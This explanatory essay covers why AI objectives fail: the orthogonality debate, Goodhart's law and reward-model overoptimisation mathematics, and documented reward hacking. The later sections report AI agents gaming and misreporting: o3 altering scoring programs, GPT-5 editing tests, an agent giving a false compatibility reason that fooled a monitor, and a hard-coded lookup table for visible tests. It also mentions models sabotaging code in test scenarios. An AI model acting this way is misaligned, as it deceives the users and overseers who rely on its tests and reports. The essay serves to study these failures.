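The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned the objection into one about ethics. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argued that the standard case for AI as a threat to humanity's survival uses two different notions of intelligence. The claim that AI will get beyond human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching whatever goal one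 already has. They concluded that the case fails because no single notion of intelligence makes both claims true.

General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics. If a superintelligence surpasses us at everything, it should surpass us at ethical reasoning too, realize that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and do something else instead. Müller and Cannon illustrated this with a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon asked why it would never also think that killing all humans is bad.

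The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He pointed out that being able to consider a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A superintelligent machine can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it will reject the idea because it is intelligent. The Go machine's only goal is to win at Go, so by its standard an outcome is bad only if it wins fewer games. It can consider whether killing everyone would be bad in that sense and correctly conclude that it wouldn't be if the number of wins stayed the same.

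He gave a similar account of how a paperclip machine would reflect on its goal. Suppose something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. If somebody tells it that it is breaking the Ten Commandments, it can agree and still go on making paperclips.

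Häggström allowed for one possible exception, in which objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims, and he doubted that all three are true. He also admitted that his defence was a little circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

His reply still refutes the idea that understanding ethics is enough to make a machine ethical. Plenty of fraudsters could explain very well why fraud is wrong. He didn't show that real machines will have a single fixed goal against which they measure everything else, though his argument didn't require it. Müller and Cannon accepted that an AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do "very significant damage" if people designed or used it badly. This covers most of the plausible cases, because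 a badly chosen objective can do harm in a system that nobody would call superintelligent.

### What changed with language models

Until then, both sides were mostly arguing about machines that nobody had built, but by 2025 people could examine real ones. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, so they pick up vaguely human-like goals along with the ability to reason. According to the older arguments, better reasoning should bring a tendency to maximise, but these models didn't seem to be maximisers of any kind. Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine one of them counting and recounting a pile of paperclips until it had used up the world.

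Their evidence came mostly from how models behave in conversation, where imitation would show most. Even so, it is better evidence about language models than any guess based on the number of possible goals. It also makes the literal-minded genie look dated, since a person who asks a chatbot for help with a noisy neighbour does not have to tell it that killing the neighbour is unacceptable.

Salib and Goldstein thought this might not last. Developers had begun to train language models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and to reward whatever chain of reasoning led to a correct answer. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, learned in a similar way and developed strategies that no human would have taught it. A model rewarded for results is less bound to human methods, so its goals could drift away from human ones.

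Imitating people doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Salib and Goldstein observed that humans are dangerous to one another. The familiar proxy problem also returns when a task is checked automatically. A program can pass every check without doing what the customer needed, even though the model that wrote it may understand those needs quite well.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

If language models aren't maximisers, perhaps their failures have no goal behind them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a failing model consistently pursues the wrong goal, like the paperclip machine, or is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

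They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias. Variance measures how much the model's answers scatter around that average. The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the errors are perfectly consistent, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

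The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where an automatic test either passes or fails. If a test passes in a fraction p of the runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and their sum is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by that sum, which for a single test is p, the chance that running the model again would fix a failure. A test that the model's code fails in all 30 runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that it passes in 27 of the 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

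The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that stronger ones have since overtaken. The tasks included advanced science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. In one case, which the team picked because it was extreme, Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. A machine with a settled drive for self-preservation would presumably have answered more consistently.

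In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take more reasoning, so to check whether difficulty explained this, the team split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The results for model size were mixed. In larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The team also trained its own small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned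 the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded in a blog post that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry. One critic objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that their measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet it counts as almost completely incoherent. The critic also thought the results for model size, if anything, leaned against their conclusion.

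The programming example confirms that the critic was right about the measure, because a test that nearly always passes gets a score close to 1. In comments on the critique, members of the team agreed that their wording had caused confusion and that they had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and they revised the blog post. They stood by the finding about longer tasks, which has the best evidence. That finding is evidence against the view that every failure comes from a hidden goal, but it doesn't show that purposeful failures are rare. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios.

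More importantly here, the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* had clear right answers. Near the end, the paper divides bias into two parts, which correspond roughly to inner misalignment and misspecification. The team believed that misspecification was negligible in their experiments. But they worried that it would come to dominate where developers choose a poor objective, because they expected greater capability to shrink the other sources of error.

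The objection about stupidity applies to a machine that tries to do what its user means but fails because it takes the words too literally. More intelligence can fix that problem, so Hibbard and Pinker were right to find it implausible in a superintelligence. But more intelligence won't fix an assistant whose developers reward it for clicks, because the better it understands its customers, the better it can predict which false answers they will like.

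## How can a sensible goal fail without anyone noticing?

Suppose the company with the customer assistant has its model draft 100 answers to each question, scores every draft with a reward model, and sends the highest-scoring one. The reward model has no overall bias, and more useful answers tend to get higher scores, so it is a decent proxy for usefulness. The answers the company sends will still be less useful than their scores indicate, and the company can't detect the shortfall from the scores alone.

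### The best of a hundred

Let U be the true value of an answer and E the reward model's error. The score is then

X = U + E

Assume that U and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An average answer then has a true value of 0. The expected result of picking the top score takes four steps to work out:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so X has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414.
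2. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.508 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The winning score therefore averages 1.414 × 2.508, or about 3.55.
4. U and E have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each supplies half of it. The winner's true value averages about 1.77.

If the true value U and the error E have different variances, the true value's share of the score is Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E)). Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), while studying reward models at OpenAI.

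The proxy is well worth using here. A random choice would average 0, and a perfect judge of the same 100 drafts would average 2.51. The proxy's choices average about 1.78, or 71 per cent of what is possible. But the company records an average of 3.55, and half of that is luck in the scoring. Drafting more answers raises the true value and the recorded score in the same proportion. Gao and colleagues pointed out that if this were the only effect, true value would never fall as the score rose.

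### When rare errors are large

This reassuring result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the reward model scores most answers perfectly, but overrates one in 200 by ten points and underrates another one in 200 by the same amount. Perhaps the answers it overrates are those that quote an official-sounding refund policy that doesn't exist. The error still has mean 0 and variance 1, but an overrated answer now outscores almost any other, however bad it is.

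| Drafts per question | Score, bell-curve errors | True value, bell-curve errors | Score, rare large errors | True value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

The chance that at least one draft is overrated is 39 per cent with 100 drafts and 92 per cent with 500. The extra drafts nearly double the score and halve the true value, so a manager who looked only at the scores would think the change was a great success.

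Errors in this example never exceed ten points, so a much wider search eventually helps. Among 10,000 drafts, about 50 are overrated, and the best of those is a good answer. A wider search doesn't help in this way if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. No matter how wide the search is, there are then still larger, rarer errors to find.

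Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in the limit. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[U | X ≥ t] → E[U] as t → ∞

As the required score rises, the average true value of the answers that reach it falls back to the average for randomly picked answers. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average true value instead rises without limit.

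As a safeguard, developers who train a model against a reward model often penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. This penalty may fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The model could then earn a very high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, by very occasionally producing an answer whose score is enormously inflated.

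This doesn't seem to describe the reward models that people use. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones by scoring tens of thousands of texts and by searching for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. But light tails are only reassuring if the errors are also independent of true value, and they thought this was probably not the case in practice.

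In one example, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but scores mediocre ones erratically, with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages 0 at every level of quality. Yet only about one answer in a billion deserves a score above 6, while roughly one in a thousand is a mediocre answer that gets such a score by luck. Almost every answer that scores above 6 is therefore mediocre.

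Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the theory to errors that depend on true value. They found that for bell curves, true value keeps rising with the score as long as it varies more than the error does. They also constructed a case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest for the least valuable outcomes. In that case, raising the score drives true value to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

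### How many checks would catch it?

A machine that makes paperclips for someone who wanted customer service fails its first trial, because everything it produces is wrong. A proxy that misleads only now and then is much harder to catch. If a fraction p of cases are failures, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the reviewers need

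1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When every case fails (p = 1), one check is enough. When 2% fail (p = 0.02), the formula gives 148.3, so they need 149 checks. If they recognise only half of the failures they see, the effective rate drops to 0.01 and they need 299.

These figures assume that reviewers draw their cases at random from actual use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the cases are independent of one another. They also assume that reviewers miss failures at random, which is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose half the failures are garbled answers and half are fluent falsehoods, and the reviewers notice only the garbled ones. Their 299 checks will probably turn up some garbled answers, which the developers can then fix. The falsehoods will remain, however many more cases the same people check.

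Even a failure that reviewers recognise may not alarm them. They would see about three on average in 149 checks and might reasonably put those down to ordinary imperfection. At the same rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would fail 20,000 times a day.

The chance of finding the problem also depends on which answers the company checks. In the example with rare large errors, only one draft in 200 is overrated, so the company would need to check 598 ordinary drafts for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But if it sends each customer the highest-rated of 500 drafts, 92 per cent of customers get an overrated answer. Checking the answers customers receive would expose the problem almost at once, unless the reviewers also believe the invented refund policy. They might well believe it if the reward model learned its mistake from their judgements.

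### Goodhart's law

People encountered this problem long before reward models existed. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Goodhart's law goes back to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin reformulated it, and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A more cautious version is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

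The wording leaves open why the measure gets worse. Gao and colleagues adopted a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four causes. Take the length of an answer as a proxy for its quality:

- **Regressional:** length is only roughly related to quality, so choosing the longest answer partly selects for irrelevant variation. This is the effect in the bell-curve model.
- **Extremal:** longer answers were better within the range that developers tested, but the relationship breaks down for answers ten times as long.
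- **Causal:** informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** a system works out how it is being measured and deliberately manipulates the measure.

Even when a machine isn't trying to deceive anyone, a regressional error makes the results of optimising a proxy worse than expected, and an extremal error can make further optimisation harmful.

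### Rising scores, falling quality

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before quality suffers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" instead. This model compared pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimised a language model against these proxies and tracked its gold score.

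The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. They called this overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the team generated n answers and chose the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and when they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, it followed

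R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The team arrived at this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler. A KL penalty stopped the optimisation earlier but didn't improve the trade-off.

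The team attributed the decline mainly to extremal errors, since optimisation leads to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible view from theory. They reasoned that independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause a decline, so they suspected that the answers with the largest errors also tended to be worse.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because its gold model was correct by definition, whereas human judges sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues said their set-up couldn't capture this. A real company has no gold score, so it would see only the score that keeps rising.

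Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4 as the judge, found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

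The main revision concerns data. Gao's team found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Allowing more divergence (K) helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, developers risk overoptimising. The gain also grows very slowly with extra data. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

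Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many independent draws from a bell curve with imperfect information, much like the model of the hundred drafts. To test it, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The gold standard was again a model, so it is still unclear how well the law holds for human judges.

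*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a legal reasoning model's average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between the 15th and 45th steps of training, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a client who judged them by how lawyerly they sounded would have thought they were improving. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes.

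### Can any proxy be safe to optimise?

If imperfect proxies go wrong so easily, perhaps developers should look for one that can't. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if one policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its score can never lower the true reward.

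"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

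That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first is worth 0.5 under the proxy and the second is worth 0, but to the owner they are worth 0.5 and 1.

According to the theorem, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward, unless one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. This holds whenever the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation of it. The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

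The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so every reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. If the proxy rises to the north on a map and the true reward rises to the north-east, a step of one unit north and two units west raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, and an open set of policies leaves room to take it. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score doesn't prevent this, because that set also contains an open set.

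A useful unhackable proxy exists when the list of policies is finite, as it did for the robot that never acted at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in this result, which fails when the policies' action counts all lie on a single line.

The theorem guarantees only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. The definition of hackability also covers reversals that nobody would worry about. A dishwashing robot could in principle do far more good by solving climate change and leaving the dishes dirty, so a reward for clean dishes counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues called the definition arguably too strict, and noted that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

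*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. It starts with a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. By this definition, the company that picks the best of 100 drafts with bell-curve errors isn't reward hacking, because its customers still get much better answers than they would from random drafts.

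### Do small errors stay small?

Yudkowsky has argued that an apparently small error in the values of a sufficiently powerful machine could destroy almost everything of value. In *Value is Fragile*, a post from January 2009, he claimed that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined a machine that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He claimed that there is more than one value whose omission alone would have such a result, though not that this is true of every value.

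In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky compared hoping for a good future without the right values to hoping to win a lottery. The economist Robin Hanson, who had read the whole series of posts and still disagreed, asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values at all. Another commenter agreed that relentlessly optimising an imprecise goal would probably make a dull universe, but only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all the others.

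In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questioned whether these errors were small, since removing boredom entirely sets one component of human values to zero. By the same reasoning, she wrote, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory forgets the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out. Somebody writing down human values by hand could similarly leave out boredom, and that approach seemed closer to the plan in 2009. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Grace couldn't think of a slight error of that kind that would be catastrophic.

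She added that people's values already differ, and that most people don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as worthless. Some difference from one's own values must therefore be tolerable, and the question is whether training can get a machine's values close enough. She conceded that this wouldn't help if training produced a machine that only pretended to share our values, since its real ones could be very different.

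Grace's objection is a good one against arguments that start from a missing component, but the faces are weaker evidence about optimisation. An image generator's output is a typical sample of what it has learned, like one of the company's ordinary drafts. Picking the highest-scoring image from an enormous number of candidates could produce much stranger results. In the example with rare large errors, only 1 draft in 200 was overrated, yet choosing the best of 500 produced an overrated answer nearly every time.

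Carlsmith's discussion of fragility in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* centres on extremal errors, which he thought came closest to a formal argument for Yudkowsky's view. Two sets of values may agree in familiar situations because those situations shaped them both. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of possibilities, where the agreement may break down. Carlsmith didn't consider this conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

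Carlsmith also noticed that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of a perfect experience, which on Yudkowsky's account would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but given unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. If slight differences in values are always disastrous under extreme optimisation, most people are paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view. Carlsmith doubted that things are so bleak, and suggested that whatever makes human differences tolerable might also help us understand AI.

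We can't settle this dispute with the paperclip machine, because wanting paperclips isn't a slight error in any human value. The mathematics doesn't give a general answer either, but it shows that the answer depends on how large the rare errors are, whether they fall on bad outcomes, and how hard the system optimises. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires large errors, extreme optimisation, and a machine that nobody can correct once the results start to look wrong.

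*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known reward hacking has been harmless and that developers could usually fix the objective. But it proves that, under certain conditions in a complex environment, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to produce a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

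When errors are rare but large, the company would do best to generate about 40 drafts per question. It can't find that number from its scores, because they are higher at 100 drafts and higher still at 500.

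## What have real systems done with plausible rewards?

The customer-service company and its hundred drafts are invented, but real developers have run into the same problem many times, usually with a measure that a sensible colleague would have approved.

### The boat that didn't race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The researchers wanted the agent to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward.

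Using points as the reward seemed reasonable, since a boat that raced well would pass plenty of targets and the game already kept score. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing, but someone who saw only the scores would have thought it raced better than people did.

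Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as a problem with reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. Shaping makes learning easier, because an untrained boat might blunder about for a very long time before it finished a single race. But it can also change which behaviour scores best, unless the extra reward is "potential-based". This means that the reward depends only on the change in some measure of progress, Φ. Ignoring any discount for delay, moving from state s to state s′ then earns

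F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the boat's distance along the course, a boat that circles the lagoon loses as much reward moving backward along the course as it gains moving forward, so its total for each lap is zero. In CoastRunners, the boat gained points for every target it hit and never lost them.

Krakovna also keeps a public list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. People seem to repeat the entertaining entries most often, though this is only an impression. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, gives three early examples: the boat, a simulated body that exploited a bug to scoot along instead of walking, and a simulated claw meant to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which fooled the person watching it. The claw case deserves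 more attention than the other two because human feedback was one of the remedies OpenAI had suggested for the boat.

A burning boat going round in circles makes a good story partly because anyone can see what is wrong with it. Choosing examples because they are entertaining therefore favours obvious failures.

### Cost as a measure of need

An American health-care algorithm failed with no visible sign that anything was wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that affected millions of patients. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The true objective was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

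The developers had good reasons to predict costs. Sicker people generally receive more care, insurers already record what that care costs, and the schemes existed partly to save money. Much of the industry did the same. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. The developers had also excluded race from the data.

Obermeyer's team obtained the program's risk scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the scheme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The team then simulated a fairer choice by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below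 it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The program was good at predicting cost, the task its developers had set. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so a check on its cost predictions would have shown little bias. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program underestimated their need even when it predicted their costs accurately. The team suggested several reasons for the gap, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

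Doctors provided a check but corrected very little. The hospital asked them to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the people who joined the scheme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and picking the sickest among them would have made it 26.9 per cent.

Outside researchers found the problem and published their findings in October 2019, when the fault was at least four years old. The manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed it. Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the method the same, and the excess fell by 84 per cent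 to 7,758.

Medicine also has a documented case similar to the story about the network that recognised cloudy weather instead of tanks. Researchers trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, but, as Rogero recounts, the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

### Passing the tests

Programmers check their work with automated tests, which run a program on examples and compare the results with the right answers. Developers who train coding agents want software that works, and they reward the agents for passing tests. This is a sensible proxy, because human programmers have relied on tests for decades and a computer can run thousands of them without anyone reading the code.

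METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains much of the early evidence that agents exploit this proxy. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, looked mainly at OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies about 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it cheated every time. For example, it altered the scoring program or found the answer the scorer had already worked out. METR suspected that o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder.

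The boat's agent had no general knowledge of racing, so it couldn't have known that it was missing the point. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it to behave made little difference. On one task, METR ran each version of the instructions 20 times:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
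| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

None of these instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. Each was tested in 20 runs, and the results differed by only a few runs, which is too little to conclude that appealing to the designer's intentions makes the behaviour more common. METR also pays people for high scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way.

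METR found the cheating by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another model flag runs for a person to read. When it tried both methods on the same runs from an older model, both caught two cheats, but checking high scores missed two others and the monitoring model missed one. The true rates may therefore be a good deal higher. METR still thought the cheating it had seen was mostly benign, because o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

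### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

It isn't always clear whether a clever solution is cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the agents to prioritise the instructions and not to alter the tests, so any agent that passed had broken a rule.

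On 349 tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when one test had a wrong answer, and 54 per cent when the tests also contradicted each other. On 103 self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong test answer each, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5 had no honest way to pass in any of these cases, so the figures don't estimate how often it cheated in ordinary work.

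The wording of the instructions mattered much more here than in METR's experiment. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under loose instructions to 1 per cent under instructions to stop and point out any flawed test. On the real software tasks, letting it end the task by asking for human help cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent, although the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These changes may have worked better than METR's instructions because they gave the agent another acceptable way to finish, while METR's only prohibited a method.

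Zhong and colleagues also used Claude models as monitors to detect the cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the real software. In one case they missed, an agent had instructions to stop a program from relying on outdated settings, but a faulty test required the program to prefer them. The agent satisfied the test and said it was preserving compatibility with older versions. The monitor accepted this reason, which programmers often give legitimately.

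### Programs that only look finished

An agent can pass every test and still fail its users without doing anything that counts as cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). They wrote two sets of tests for each task. The agents could see and run the first set, which checked each feature separately. The second set was hidden and combined the same features as a real user would, but required nothing beyond the written specification.

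Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent wrote a database program with separate pieces of code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering them. It passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't share information and requests that combined them failed. Failures of this kind were common, and deliberate exploits were rare.

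The most blatant exploit involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent worked out the correct output for each visible test in advance and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests, much as the company in the previous section sends out its overrated drafts.

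Adding more tests had mixed effects on the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The gaps also tended to be larger in bigger projects, where nobody has time to read all the code. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

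Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", which is a little misleading because a weak model that writes buggy code will have a large gap even if it never cheats. This probably helps explain why Zhao's team found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Zhong's team generally found more cheating in them. The distinction between cheating and writing buggy code matters to someone who wants to know what a model is trying to do, but both leave the customer with a broken program.

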